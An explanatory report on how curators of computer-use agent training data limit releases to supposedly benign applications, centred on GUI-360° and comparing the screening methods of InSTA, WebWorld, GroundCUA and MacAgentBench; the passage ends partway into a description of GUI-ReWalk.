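# Limiting the release of agent training data to benign applications

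## What agent training data is and what it means to restrict its release

Agent training data consists of step-by-step recordings of people or AI systems doing tasks in software. Developers use the recordings to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through actions such as clicking, typing or running commands. Research groups and companies publish many of these recordings so that others can train on them too. Some publish only recordings from programs they consider harmless, citing the risk of misuse. *GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case, with a dataset that covers only Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

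### How a computer-use agent works

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through its screen. It receives the user's instruction and a screenshot, writes a short passage of reasoning, and outputs one action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates or a string of text to type. The computer executes the action, the agent receives a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the agent declares the task finished or hits a step limit. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara et al., 2025) calls this design "pixel-in, action-out" because its agent works from the picture of a web page and not from the page's code. Other agents also receive a list of the buttons, menus and text fields on the screen, or can call commands that a program offers, such as one that inserts a table into a Word document.

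The best agents now do routine office work this way with few errors. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the leading models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports a score of 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld, a benchmark with a wider range of desktop tasks. These are closed models from large companies, whereas published training data matters more for smaller models that anyone can download and train further.

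### What one trajectory contains

A trajectory is the step-by-step record of one attempt at a task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, define it as a sequence, which in slightly simplified notation is

(I, ⟨s₀, a₀⟩, ⟨s₁, a₁⟩, …, ⟨sₙ, aₙ⟩)

Here I is the instruction, sᵢ is the state of the computer at step i (in practice, a screenshot) and aᵢ is the action taken at that step. The last action ends the task. For AgentNet, the dataset that Wang and colleagues published, human annotators performed the tasks on their own computers. For GUI-360°, an agent performed the tasks inside a collection pipeline, which is software that generates tasks, runs agents on them and records the trajectories. Successful GUI-360° trajectories average between seven and eight steps, and AgentNet trajectories average nearly nineteen.

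Published records usually contain more than the formula requires. Each step in GUI-360° includes several screenshots, a tree of the interface elements with their names and positions, the agent's written observation and reasoning, the action with its exact arguments, and a flag for whether the task continues or ends. The records also include an automatic assessment of the outcome.

One task that Mu and colleagues mention is making the text "Hello World" bold in an open document. The table sketches a possible three-step trajectory for this task. The fields follow GUI-360°, but the coordinates and wording are illustrative.

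| Step | Screenshot | Interface elements (extract) | Reasoning | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A document with the line "Hello World" in plain type | Page area; Bold button, off | The cursor has to be at the start of the line | Click at (212, 340) | Continue |
| 2 | The cursor stands before the "H" | Page area; Bold button, off | Shift and End together select the rest of the line | Type Shift+End | Continue |
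| 3 | "Hello World" is highlighted | Bold button, off, at (148, 96) | Bold will apply to the selected words | Click at (148, 96) | Finish |

After the third step, the pipeline takes another screenshot. The words are now bold, and a second model, acting as judge, marks the attempt as successful.

### How trajectories improve an agent

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Fine-tuning on trajectories mostly teaches the model to imitate the recorded actions. The developer splits each trajectory into steps and, for each step, gives the model the instruction, the history so far and the current screenshot. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded action more probable. In the notation above, the model learns P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ), the probability of the next action given everything before it. From the third row of the table, it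 would learn that clicking the Bold button is the likely next action given this instruction and a highlighted line on the screen.

Training on agent data can improve a model substantially. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on GUI-360° and tested it on held-out tasks. Working from screenshots alone, the model got 17.5% of steps right before training and 50.1% after. A step counted as right only if the type of action, its arguments and the status flag all matched the record. The test tasks came from the same three office programs as the training data, so the figures measure improvement only in those programs.

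How the developer prepares the data matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues first trained on bare pairs of screenshots and actions, and the resulting model completed only 4.4% of the tasks on OSWorld. They then had another model write out detailed reasoning for every step, including reflections on earlier mistakes, and changed the mix of training data. Their largest model reached 45.0% on a revised version of the benchmark. (It is also a much bigger model, so the added reasoning can't take credit for the whole difference.)

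More recent work relies on large models to produce the trajectories. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 carry out web tasks, kept the attempts that passed three separate checks, and fine-tuned small models on them. Their mid-sized model completes 63.4% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on popular websites, about 29 percentage points more than its predecessor. Trajectories, in other words, can carry part of a large closed model's skill over to a small one that anybody can run. That makes them useful to researchers, and it is also why some curators worry about who else might use them. (A curator is the person or team that decides what goes into a dataset and how to release it.)

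### The misuse that curators name

Mu and colleagues warn of unauthorised manipulation of systems and exploitation of accessibility features. In *Not All Graphs Are Maps*, Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2026), who work on phone agents, warn of spam, automated account creation and unauthorised actions on people's accounts.

None of this takes unusual skills. Clicking, typing, dragging and scrolling work in any graphical interface, as Mu and colleagues point out when they describe their set of actions. An agent that clicks on a line, types a key combination and clicks on Bold would use the same actions to fill in a sign-up form, by clicking on a field, typing a name and clicking on Submit. Repeating that task a thousand times with false names is automated account creation.

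Windows has an accessibility interface called UI Automation, which exists mainly for screen readers and similar aids. According to Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview*, it gives other programs access to most of the elements on the desktop and lets them operate those elements without the usual mouse and keyboard input. GUI-360° takes its lists of interface elements from UI Automation. Peled (2025), in *Coyote in the Wild*, reported the first confirmed malicious use of the interface, by malware that collects the credentials of users in Brazil. Because Coyote is conventional malware, the case shows that the interface can be abused, but it is not evidence that anyone has trained an agent on published trajectories for the same purpose. Mu and colleagues cite no such incident.

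### What a curator can restrict

A curator can limit a release by application, task, on-screen content, artefact or user.

Restricting the application is the simplest of these to describe. GUI-360°, for example, covers only three office programs.

A curator can also keep an application but leave out some of the tasks people do in it. Orsini and colleagues did this in DestBench, which is a benchmark rather than training data and covers twenty Android apps, including Amazon, Instagram and WhatsApp. Each task stops at the screen just before the consequential act, so an agent has to find the right page but never buys, sends or deletes anything or changes sensitive settings. Orsini and colleagues note that these final actions are the ones most relevant to abuse.

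A harmless task in a harmless program can still display somebody's name or address, so screen content is a separate concern from the choice of tasks and programs. *DigitalCoach* (2026), a dataset about coaching people in computer use, reviews every transcript by hand and removes personally identifying information before release, but keeps the tasks themselves.

The artefact is what the curator releases, which may be the trajectories, the environments (the simulated programs or websites in which agents run) or the code of the collection pipeline. A team can publish one of these while withholding or altering another. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of the network traffic that agents generate, includes the agents' execution logs only in sanitised form, to make it harder to train another model on them for malicious ends. A release can also be partial for reasons unrelated to safety. The public part of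 AgentNet contains only some of the trajectories recorded on Ubuntu, because Moonshot AI, the company that annotated them, agreed to release only 5,000.

Finally, a curator can leave the data as it is and restrict who may use it, or for what. *Just Do It!?* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which some tasks contain images of weapons or threatening material, and its release plan consists of a content warning and an agreement on responsible use. Licences and gated access take the same approach. Gated access requires users to identify themselves, accept terms or obtain approval before downloading.

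Context restriction means releasing data only from application contexts that the curator judges benign. An application context is the program, website or kind of task in which somebody recorded a trajectory. To be effective, the restriction usually has to cover both the application and the task. For example, people can write a fraudulent invoice in Word, and a curator who checks only the name of the program would release that trajectory. Redacting a name or requiring a signature is not context restriction, because neither changes which programs and tasks the data covers.

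### Three motives

A curator may leave banking websites out of a dataset to prevent misuse, such as someone training an agent to steal; to protect privacy, because the screenshots would show real account balances; or to avoid side effects during collection, such as the recording agent transferring real money by accident. The published data would look the same in all three cases, but the distinction matters because the three concerns need different remedies.

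Privacy concerns the people whose information appears in the recordings. To protect it, Lu, Shao and colleagues (2024) registered temporary accounts and entered no personal information when creating *GUI Odyssey*. They did not have to exclude whole categories of software to do this, and their dataset spans 201 phone apps, with tasks that include shopping and social media.

The concern about side effects is what an agent might do to the outside world while the pipeline is recording. Awadallah and colleagues, collecting data for Fara-7B, made their agent stop at every "critical point", meaning a step such as a purchase or a job application that would need the user's permission. They acknowledged that this left the model with no training data for anything beyond those points. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark that runs on the live internet, similarly limits its tasks to low-impact activities such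 as searching and comparing.

To avoid side effects, Awadallah and colleagues still barred their Fara-1.5 agent from creating accounts or posting on forums on live websites. They also built six sandboxed replicas of common services, including email, a calendar and marketplaces, and reset the database after each attempt. In a replica, the agent can send a message or complete a booking without it reaching anyone. The team added these trajectories to the training data, which therefore includes the kind of final action that Orsini and colleagues had left out because of concerns about abuse. They released the resulting models under a permissive licence.

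Disposable accounts and sandboxes do nothing to prevent misuse. An agent that learns to send messages in a simulated mailbox could also send them from a real one, even if the training messages were fictitious. Of the three motives, only preventing misuse is a reason to withhold a trajectory that shows no real person and caused no disruption when the pipeline recorded it.

Ethics statements often blur the distinction between concerns about privacy, licensing and harmful content. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) presents its choice of open-source programs with permissive licences as a privacy measure, and mentions filtering harmful content a few lines later. A permissive licence sets out what others may do with the software, but it doesn't remove names that appear on the screen, and it's hard to tell from the statement which concern decided the choice of programs.

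Mu and colleagues also group the motives together when they exclude scenarios that could pose "privacy, security, or safety risks". By their account, the dataset contains no personal information and every trajectory ran in a controlled sandbox. Privacy and side effects were therefore largely under control before they chose which programs to release, and they give misuse as the reason for the limit itself.

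## GUI-360°, a dataset limited to Word, Excel and PowerPoint

Seventeen researchers, fourteen of them at Microsoft, created GUI-360°. Mu and colleagues posted their paper on 6 November 2025 and made the full dataset public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They describe the limit to three office programs as a safety measure only in the ethics statement, near the end of the paper. When they explain how they built the dataset, they cover the same three programs but don't mention misuse.

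### The ethics statement

Mu and colleagues give two examples of how people could misuse software that automates graphical interfaces: "unauthorized system manipulation" and "exploitation of accessibility features". To reduce the risk, they restrict the release to "non-sensitive application contexts (Word, Excel, PowerPoint)" and exclude scenarios that could threaten privacy, security or safety. They intend the dataset solely for academic research on agents' robustness, generalisation and evaluation. They report evaluating all models under responsible-use guidelines and encourage other researchers to follow the same principles.

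The team doesn't define "non-sensitive", name the guidelines, or give an example of a scenario it excluded. Anyone can verify the limit on programs by opening the data, but the excluded scenarios are harder to verify because readers can look for them only in the description of the pipeline.

The limit also fits one of the two examples of misuse better than the other. An agent that has practised only in office programs has had no practice in, say, changing a computer's security settings. But the pipeline itself relies on an accessibility feature, the Windows interface UI Automation, to read the almost 22 million annotated interface elements that come with the screenshots. UI Automation works the same way in other Windows programs, so leaving those programs out doesn't remove the technique from the data.

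### From search queries to executable tasks

The pipeline starts from questions that people ask about office software. Mu and colleagues collected 78,153 of them from the programs' built-in help, forums and question-and-answer sites, and search engines. About 90% came from search engines. The team wanted tasks that reflect what users often need. Most such requests are innocuous, but the team doesn't describe choosing the queries because they were innocuous.

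An agent can't act on a question like "How to make text bold?" without a document to work on. A GPT model therefore identified what each query requires, such as text, a table or an image, then grouped similar queries and described a suitable starting file for each group. The team used these descriptions to build 66 "environment templates" by hand: 30 for Word, 30 for Excel and 6 for PowerPoint. They estimate that these templates support about 95% of the queries.

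The next stage, task instantiation, turns a vague query into a specific request. A language model compares the query with descriptions and screenshots of the templates, picks the best match and rewrites the query to fit it. For example, the question about bold text becomes an instruction to make particular words bold in the open document. The pipeline discards queries that match no template. Because the agent always works on one of the 66 templates, the screenshots show documents the team prepared rather than real users' files, which does much to protect privacy.

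### Five filters, all of them about feasibility

A language model then screened 79,075 candidate tasks and kept 59,553 (75.3%). The candidates slightly outnumber the queries, presumably because the team also added synthetic variants. The table lists the five grounds for rejection and the share of candidates each one removed.

| Ground for rejection | What it covers | Word | Excel | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
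| Cross-application dependency | Tasks that need another program, the file manager, system settings or a printer | 15.61% | 13.27% | 12.13% |
| Missing template content | Tasks that need a table, chart or other object absent from the file | 2.93% | 4.18% | 7.51% |
| Not executable | Vague wishes and general questions with no concrete action | 1.56% | 1.68% | 3.65% |
| Version management | Checking, updating or downgrading the program | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
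| Irrelevant or invalid | Anything else that is off-topic, ambiguous or infeasible | 2.70% | 6.98% | 1.46% |
| Kept | | 77.02% | 73.76% | 74.97% |

None of the five is a test for misuse. Mu and colleagues justify them by saying that an agent must be able to carry out each task reliably with the file it is given. They reject version management, for instance, because the result depends on the system and other external factors.

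The cross-application rule comes closest to a safety filter in its effects. It accounts for about two thirds of the rejected Word tasks and about half of those rejected in Excel and in PowerPoint. It removes tasks involving File Explorer or system settings, which could teach an agent something useful for manipulating a computer without permission. But it also removes printing, and even the team's own example of typical desktop work, which is to find a table in a document, transform it in Excel and copy the results into PowerPoint. Nobody would withhold that task for fear of misuse. The rule makes sense as a way to keep every task inside one program, and any safety benefit is a by-product.

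A harmful request can also pass all five filters. For example, the instruction "Change the account number in the payment table to 4471 0283" could pass with a template that contains such a table, because it is concrete, needs only Word and refers to something in the file. It could be routine bookkeeping or the main step in a payment fraud. Telling the two apart would require information about who is asking and what will happen to the document, and the task description contains neither. The GPT models that ran the pipeline may have refused some openly harmful requests, but Mu and colleagues do not report any refusals.

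The paper also describes no other stage at which the team removed tasks because of what the tasks would do. The excluded scenarios in the ethics statement may therefore be tasks that the cross-application rule happened to remove, or tasks that the team left out in a way the paper doesn't describe.

### Execution and validation

The team ran the remaining tasks on fifteen virtual Windows 11 machines. The planning component of its agent, TrajAgent, breaks each request into smaller parts and passes them to worker agents. At every step, a worker chooses an action, and a recorder saves the state of the screen before and after. TrajAgent runs each task in Windows Sandbox, an isolated copy of Windows, and restores a clean state afterward.

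Each task got up to two attempts. An agent based on GPT-4o completed 11.6% of the tasks, and GPT-4.1 then completed 16.4% of those that GPT-4o had failed. Together they completed 26.1%, even though the tasks were everyday office requests and the filters had already removed the infeasible ones.

Another agent based on GPT-4.1 decided which attempts had succeeded. It split each request into several criteria, examined the screenshots, actions and final state, and passed a trajectory only if it met every criterion. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 86 of 100 randomly sampled trajectories. That is good enough for filtering at scale, though it implies that a noticeable minority of trajectories are mislabelled.

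After validation, the team carries out what it calls data sanitisation. Here this means deleting steps that lack an action, a screenshot or essential metadata, though the term often refers to removing sensitive material. In the ethics statement, Mu and colleagues list validation, sanitisation and structuring (conversion to a standard format) among their precautions, and credit them with lowering the risk of "harmful insights or erroneous model behaviors". These precautions should reduce errors, because they catch faulty recordings. They offer little protection against harmful content, since a complete and successful recording of a harmful task would pass all of them.

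### What the release contains

Mu and colleagues split the successful trajectories into a training set and a test benchmark, and they also published the failed trajectories.

| Part | Trajectories | Steps | Average steps per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 13,750 | 105,368 | 7.7 |
| Benchmark | 3,439 | 26,284 | 7.6 |
| Failed attempts | 62,170 | 1,093,525 | 17.6 |
| Total | 79,359 | 1,225,177 | 15.4 |

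Failures make up 89% of GUI-360°'s headline figure of more than 1.2 million steps. Word accounts for 41.0% of the tasks, Excel for 31.6% and PowerPoint for 27.4%. The tasks include formatting and reviewing text, entering data, writing formulas, making charts, and designing slides.

Failed attempts are useful in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions as well as from examples to imitate. Mu and colleagues cite an earlier Microsoft project, *Large Action Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), as their precedent for this. That project trained an agent for Word in several stages. The last stage used 1,788 failed trajectories and raised the share of test tasks that the agent got right from 79.3% to 81.2%.

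The failed runs also complicate the claim that the data covers only benign contexts. The filters screen a task before an agent attempts it, so they can't control what the agent does afterwards. An agent that gets confused in Word could open an unrelated dialog box or another program, and the failed attempts are on average more than twice as long as the successful ones. GUI-360° describes no check on what the agents did in the failed runs beyond whether they completed the task. There is no evidence that any agent opened anything sensitive, and a clean sandbox contains little sensitive material. Still, a curator who wants to restrict the context of a release would need to inspect the recorded actions as well as the requests.

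### What training on the data achieved

In published results from late 2025, Mu and colleagues tested two skills before and after fine-tuning. One is grounding, which means finding the right point on the screen for an action described in words. The other is action prediction, in which the model must also choose the action.

Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's grounding score from 35.8% to 82.3%. UI-TARS-1.5 7B, which its developers had already specialised for graphical interfaces, rose from 62.3% to 82.5%. Their nearly equal final scores suggest that the new data supplied most of what both models needed for these three programs. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25.3% without fine-tuning.

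When Qwen2.5-VL-7B predicted actions from screenshots alone, training raised its score from 17.5% to 50.1%. Much of the improvement came from the details of each action, such as the coordinates of a click. In Word, the share of steps with wrong details fell from 84.2% to 50.6%. The model was already fairly good at choosing the type of action in Word, which it got right 63.0% of the time before training and 81.2% after.

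The gain was smaller when the models also received the list of controls from the accessibility interface. In that setting, the same model rose from 14.2% to 25.8%, and GPT-4.1 reached 39.2% without fine-tuning.

If the fine-tuned model had an independent 50% chance of getting each step right, it would finish a task of average length about once in 200 attempts. This underestimates the completion rate, because the benchmark marks a step as wrong if it differs from the recording, even when the step would have worked just as well. Still, the estimate indicates that the model was not yet a dependable office assistant, and it would have been equally undependable as a tool for misuse.

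These figures are a poor guide to what the data could do for a model today, because developers have since released other small open models. *DeskForge* (2026), a newer dataset for desktop agents, reports fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3.5-4B and a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family. Developers could also fine-tune newer models on GUI-360° instead of the models of 2025, and a stronger starting model may well gain more from the same trajectories.

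### A safety decision or a description of the scope?

Mu and colleagues write that they "restrict" the release to reduce misuse. It is unclear from the paper whether they considered a broader dataset and decided against it for safety reasons, or had already chosen the three office programs for practical reasons and later pointed out that the choice was a safe one.

The wording suggests that limiting the dataset was a safety decision, and so does the team's ability to cover more applications. TrajAgent follows the design of UFO, an earlier Windows agent by some of the same researchers. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Microsoft tested UFO in nine common Windows applications, including Outlook, File Explorer and Adobe's Acrobat Reader. Its successor, *UFO²*, has dedicated functions for email in Outlook. The researchers could probably have recorded email tasks with modest extra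 work. A team worried about misuse would be expected to leave out Outlook, because an agent that can send email is a more obvious tool for spam or fraud than one that formats slides.

The project's history suggests that GUI-360° was limited to these three programs for practical reasons rather than to prevent misuse. In the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on GUI-360°, described a similar pipeline. They sampled Bing searches that mentioned programs such as Word, Excel and PowerPoint, built template documents, had an agent carry out the tasks and used a language model to judge the results. They confined their experiments to Word "for simplicity" and called it an "ideal testbed" because it is widely used and has a complex interface with many functions. Their discussion of safety covers costly mistakes by agents, for example in financial or healthcare software, but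 not misuse of the training data. GUI-360° looks like a natural extension of this work from one office program to three.

The later paper fits this account too. In its introduction, Mu and colleagues present Word, Excel and PowerPoint as evidence of the dataset's "practical coverage". Their query counts start with those three programs, and they don't drop data from a fourth at any point in the pipeline. There were also ordinary reasons to stop at three, since each additional program would have required more handmade templates and, ideally, its own set of functions.

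The practical explanation is better supported, though both could be true. A team could start with office software because it's convenient and then leave out email because it's risky. A list of the programs the researchers considered and rejected, with reasons, would resolve the question.

What other curators can learn from the case depends on whether the team had planned to collect data from other applications. If the team gave up a planned collection of email or browser tasks, GUI-360° shows that researchers at a large company thought the risk serious enough to justify the sacrifice. If they never planned to collect anything else, they gave up nothing, and the restriction is a weak precedent for anyone who would have to discard valuable data.

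### The released framework and the general action set

Mu and colleagues make two other statements that are in tension with the restriction, which covers the recordings but not the software for making more. In the reproducibility statement, directly after the ethics statement, they promise to release all the code for data collection, the execution framework and the templates. In the introduction, they write that others can extend the templates and the pipeline to further desktop applications.

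Microsoft's public documentation for the 2024 pipeline shows roughly what extending it to another program would involve. The user writes each task as a short file that names the program, the request and the steps. The user also provides a folder of sample documents for that program, with a one-line description of each, and enters the access details for a language model. A single command then starts the software, which picks a document, fills in the missing details, filters the task, executes it and evaluates the outcome. Some of the code assumes Word's file format, so a different program would require some programming. Whoever runs the pipeline chooses the programs and tasks, and the built-in filter checks the quality of a task but not its purpose.

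Such a project can need fairly little data. For their Word agent, Wang and colleagues started from Mistral-7B, an open model that could not produce usable plans for Windows tasks. They trained it on 76,672 written plans and fewer than 4,500 trajectories. In the live program, the agent completed 71.0% of 435 tasks, compared with 63.0% for GPT-4o when both worked without screenshots. With screenshots, GPT-4o reached 75.5%. A team with access to a capable commercial model could try the same method on a program that GUI-360° leaves out. The marginal risk of releasing the framework, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing tools and data allow, depends on how much easier it makes this work.

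Mu and colleagues also write that their choice of actions lets trained agents "operate seamlessly across heterogeneous applications". The recordings combine clicking, typing, dragging and scrolling with fourteen functions for particular programs, such as inserting a table in Word or setting the value of a cell in Excel. These functions are of no use in other programs, but they make up only 19% of the steps in the training set. The other 81% use the four general actions, which work in any graphical interface.

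The phrase conflicts with the ethics statement only if it refers to desktop software in general, rather than just Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The conflict would arise because restricting the data to these three programs protects against misuse only to the extent that agents can't apply what they learn to other programs. Mu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models only on held-out tasks from the same three programs, so their results don't measure how far the skills carry over to other software.

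## How curators screen websites, applications and tasks

GUI-360° covers only three programs, but a dataset that covers dozens of applications or thousands of websites needs a screening procedure. Some curators pick the applications by hand before recording, some use a language model or a script to screen a large pool of websites, and some delete unwanted trajectories after recording. Several projects combine these methods. Curators reject many sites for reasons that have little to do with harm, for example because a site is offline, requires a password or has nothing to click on.

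### Picking applications by hand

GroundCUA, the dataset introduced in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, covers 87 desktop programs. It consists mainly of annotated screenshots, which teach an agent to find the right element on the screen. The team took most of the programs from UI-Vision, an earlier benchmark for desktop agents, and added four to better cover finance and science. The team used only open-source programs with permissive licences so that it could publish the data with few restrictions. It also wanted to cover software that earlier datasets had neglected. Annotators at a data-labelling company then made up everyday tasks for each program, such as drafting a document or running a simulation, and recorded themselves doing more than 10,000 of them.

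None of these criteria concerns what an agent could do with a program, and a curator worried about misuse would be unlikely to choose the same list. The list includes Ubuntu Terminal and Bash, which can run almost any command on a computer, as well as the messaging app Signal, the password manager Bitwarden, and four web browsers, which give access to all kinds of sites, including online banking. The ethics statement doesn't explain how the team filtered out harmful content. A hand-picked list of open-source programs is therefore not in itself evidence of context restriction.

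Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built *MacAgentBench*, a benchmark of 676 tasks in 25 macOS applications, and published trajectories for all the tasks, with screenshots, actions and results. They acknowledge that people could misuse computer-use agents to access files without authorisation or harvest credentials. They think the trajectories carry little risk of direct abuse, because they contain no real user data and record only "benign, sandboxed productivity tasks".

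Fu and colleagues built the benchmark by adapting 63 tasks from an earlier one and writing 110 new ones. The new tasks use Apple's office programs or involve frequent chores such as organising email and checking the weather. The team dropped four tasks because bugs in macOS made the automatic scoring unreliable, then made four variants of each of the remaining 169 by changing details such as file names, dates and wording. They say they designed the benchmark to cover different ways of operating the computer and different levels of complexity. "Benign" seems to be more a description of the resulting tasks than a criterion for selecting them.

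"Productivity" is also a loose description. Only 224 of the tasks (33.1%) are in the benchmark's Productivity category. Others involve Terminal, the system settings, GitHub or email, and about 82% of all tasks involve the command line. The tasks may well be harmless; one is to create a calendar and add three events. But an agent that learns to find, read and move files from the command line would use the same commands with or without the owner's permission. The claim of harmlessness is plausible for what the agents did in these recordings, but much less plausible for the applications they used.

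One advantage of a hand-picked list is that readers can inspect it. For example, anyone who doubts that Bitwarden belongs in a public dataset can see that the list includes it and object.

### How InSTA screens a million websites

*Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes InSTA, a pipeline built to gather far more websites than people could pick by hand. Earlier datasets covered at most about 200 popular sites. InSTA covers about 150,000 and selects them in four steps.

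1. The team starts from a map of the web by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages. It lists more than 300 million hosts, meaning separate addresses such as en.wikipedia.org.
2. The team ranks the hosts by PageRank, a measure of how prominently other sites link to them, and keeps the top million.
3. A language model receives the address of each site and nothing else. It can't open the site, so it relies on what it learned about the address in training and on what the name suggests. It replies either with a task of at most 20 words or with "N/A".
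4. The pipeline discards every site that got an "N/A" and sends an agent to attempt the task on each of the others.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, screened the million addresses in 14 hours and rejected about 85% of them. *InSTA*, the dataset's card by Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, lists 143,811 pairs of sites and tasks for training and 2,935 for testing, slightly fewer in total than the round figure of 150,000.

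Trabucco and colleagues prompt the model to skip sites with "mature, adult, unsafe, or harmful content", and to skip a site if it is unsure. It must also skip sites that require users to log in or create an account, such as social media, and addresses that aren't meant for human visitors. These addresses include servers that deliver images and files to other websites, and interfaces through which programs exchange data.

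The task also must not require a login or outside knowledge, and it must not change anything on the web. Trabucco and colleagues want the agent only to retrieve information, so a typical task is to find the price of a particular monitor on Amazon. To show the model what they want, they include 16 examples in each prompt, drawn at random from 100 that they wrote by hand.

Some rejections have little to do with harm. In the examples, the model should accept github.com, where one possible task is to find the most popular project on deep learning. It should reject api.github.com, which belongs to the same company and offers much of the same information, because it is meant for use by programs.

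Trabucco and colleagues give several reasons for the filter. Harmful pages could end up in datasets and pass harmful behaviour on to future agents. Social media and forums contain personal information, and agents that post or buy things would disturb the live web. To keep traffic low, the team also limits its agents to one task and ten actions per site. The team does not list misuse of the trained agents by other people as a reason for the filter, although the filter leaves out many of the sites where such misuse could happen.

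### The test on 100 websites

To measure the filter's accuracy, Trabucco and colleagues chose 50 sites that met their criteria and 50 that did not. The suitable ones include Burger King's Canadian site and a German university department's site. The team ran three models with the same prompt and compared them with a human baseline of one person who, like the models, judged each site from its address alone.

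Recall (the share of unsuitable sites that the screener rejected) and precision (the share of its rejections that were correct) matter here as well as accuracy. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Screener | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Unsuitable sites rejected (of 50) | Suitable sites rejected (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 0.77 | 1.00 | 50 | 15 |
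| GPT-4o | 95% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 50 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 49 | 2 |
| One person | 75% | 0.71 | 0.84 | 42 | 17 |

The 97% accuracy in the paper's abstract is Gemini's result. The team used Llama for the actual run because it could operate that model itself at a much lower cost. The first row therefore shows how reliable the released list is.

Trabucco and colleagues' result shows that language models recognised many website addresses that one non-expert didn't. It doesn't support their general conclusion that the models outperform human annotators at this job, because they tested only one person, who wasn't allowed to look at the websites. A human reviewer who could spend a few seconds on each home page would probably do much better, though reviewing a million pages would take thousands of hours.

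### What an 85% rejection rate implies

Llama rejected 15 of the 50 suitable sites, or 30%. If it made the same errors on the full million, the test also gives an estimate of how many of those sites were truly unsuitable. Let u be the unsuitable share. Llama rejects all of these sites and 30% of the rest, and the total has to come to 85%:

u + 0.30 × (1 − u) = 0.85

u = 0.55 / 0.70 ≈ 0.79

About 79% of the sites, or 786,000, would fail the criteria. Of the 214,000 suitable sites, Llama would keep 150,000 and wrongly reject 64,000.

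By this estimate, wrongly rejected sites make up less than 8% of all rejections, so Llama's overblocking explains only a small part of the 85% rejection rate. But they are three in ten of the sites the team could have used. GPT-4o, with an error rate of 10% on suitable sites, would have lost about 21,000 instead of 64,000. The losses are probably uneven, because a model that is given only an address and has to skip uncertain cases will tend to reject obscure sites, which InSTA was meant to add.

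Most of the rejections must come from the breadth of the criteria, since it is very unlikely that four fifths of the most prominent addresses on the web contain adult or dangerous material. Login pages, file servers and interfaces for programs probably account for many of them. The exact split is unknown because the model returns "N/A" for every rejection without giving a reason. A curator could easily fix this by having the model return a code for the criterion that applied, which would show readers how many sites the team excluded because of harm and how many for convenience.

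These figures come from a small test with only 50 suitable sites, so the true rate of wrongful rejection could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. The unsuitable share would then be between 73% and 81%, so the main conclusion still holds. A bigger concern is that the 100 hand-chosen sites may not resemble the full million, which must contain more borderline cases.

Llama's perfect recall deserves more caution, because catching 50 out of 50 unsuitable sites is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 6%. Unsuitable sites are so common in the full million that a miss rate that high would leave about 50,000 of them in the final list, or a third of everything kept. Most might be no worse than a page with a login form. But a curator who wants to promise that a large dataset contains only benign sites would need to check a random sample of the sites that passed, rather than rely on a test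 with 50 known bad examples.

### WebWorld's filters

In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) screen web pages as well as their addresses. They trained a simulator of the web, a model that predicts what a page will look like after an agent clicks or types something. Agents can practise in it without touching live websites. To train it, the researchers needed recordings from many real sites, and they took most of the addresses from two large collections of web text, one English and one Chinese.

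A script first tests whether each site is reachable. It then removes sites that contain banned keywords, such as those related to pornography, gambling or violence. Finally, a language model scores each remaining site from 0 to 1 on accessibility, suitability of content, interactivity and engineering quality. The pipeline discards sites that score below average or violate the safety rules.

| Stage | Share that passes | Left of every 1,000 addresses |
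|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 15.7% | 157 |
| Keywords | 85.2% | 134 |
| Scoring by a language model | 32% or 85.2% | 43 or 114 |

The paper gives two different figures for the share of sites kept at the last stage, the top 32% in a chart caption and 85.2% in the text beside it. The main text also gives 85.2% for the keyword stage. The 32% figure seems more likely, because discarding every site below average would normally remove far more than 15% of them.

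WebWorld, like InSTA, rejects more than 85% of its candidates, but its reasons for rejection are easier to separate. Of every 1,000 addresses, 843 are rejected because the site can't be reached and only 23 because of a banned keyword. The scoring stage removes more, but three of its four criteria concern how well the site works, so a harmless site could fail because it has a clumsy layout or nothing to click on.

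Keyword lists can also exclude benign sites and let harmful ones through. A charity that helps problem gamblers will use the word "gambling" on nearly every page, so a list can exclude it. A fake bank login page may pass because it contains only the vocabulary of a real bank. The language model may catch some of these fake pages later, but it can't restore a benign site that the list has already removed.

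Xiao and colleagues also filter the recordings. They apply keywords again, remove steps after which the page didn't change, and discard trajectories longer than 30 turns. They avoid using a language model at this stage so that the data doesn't take on one model's biases. As a result, what happened in a recording is checked only against a word list. Some of WebWorld's recordings come from crawlers that click buttons and fill in forms at random, and the list could miss a form full of false details because it may contain no banned words.

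### Deleting trajectories after collection

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) could not rely on a list of approved applications for *GUI-ReWalk* because their agent explores at random. It opens a random app on a phone or desktop computer and tries out buttons without any goal. A language model then infers from the resulting screen something a user might want to do, carries it out, and proposes a related task in another app. The agent can also install new apps. Lin and colleagues collected more than 50,000 tasks this way, averaging 22.5 steps each.

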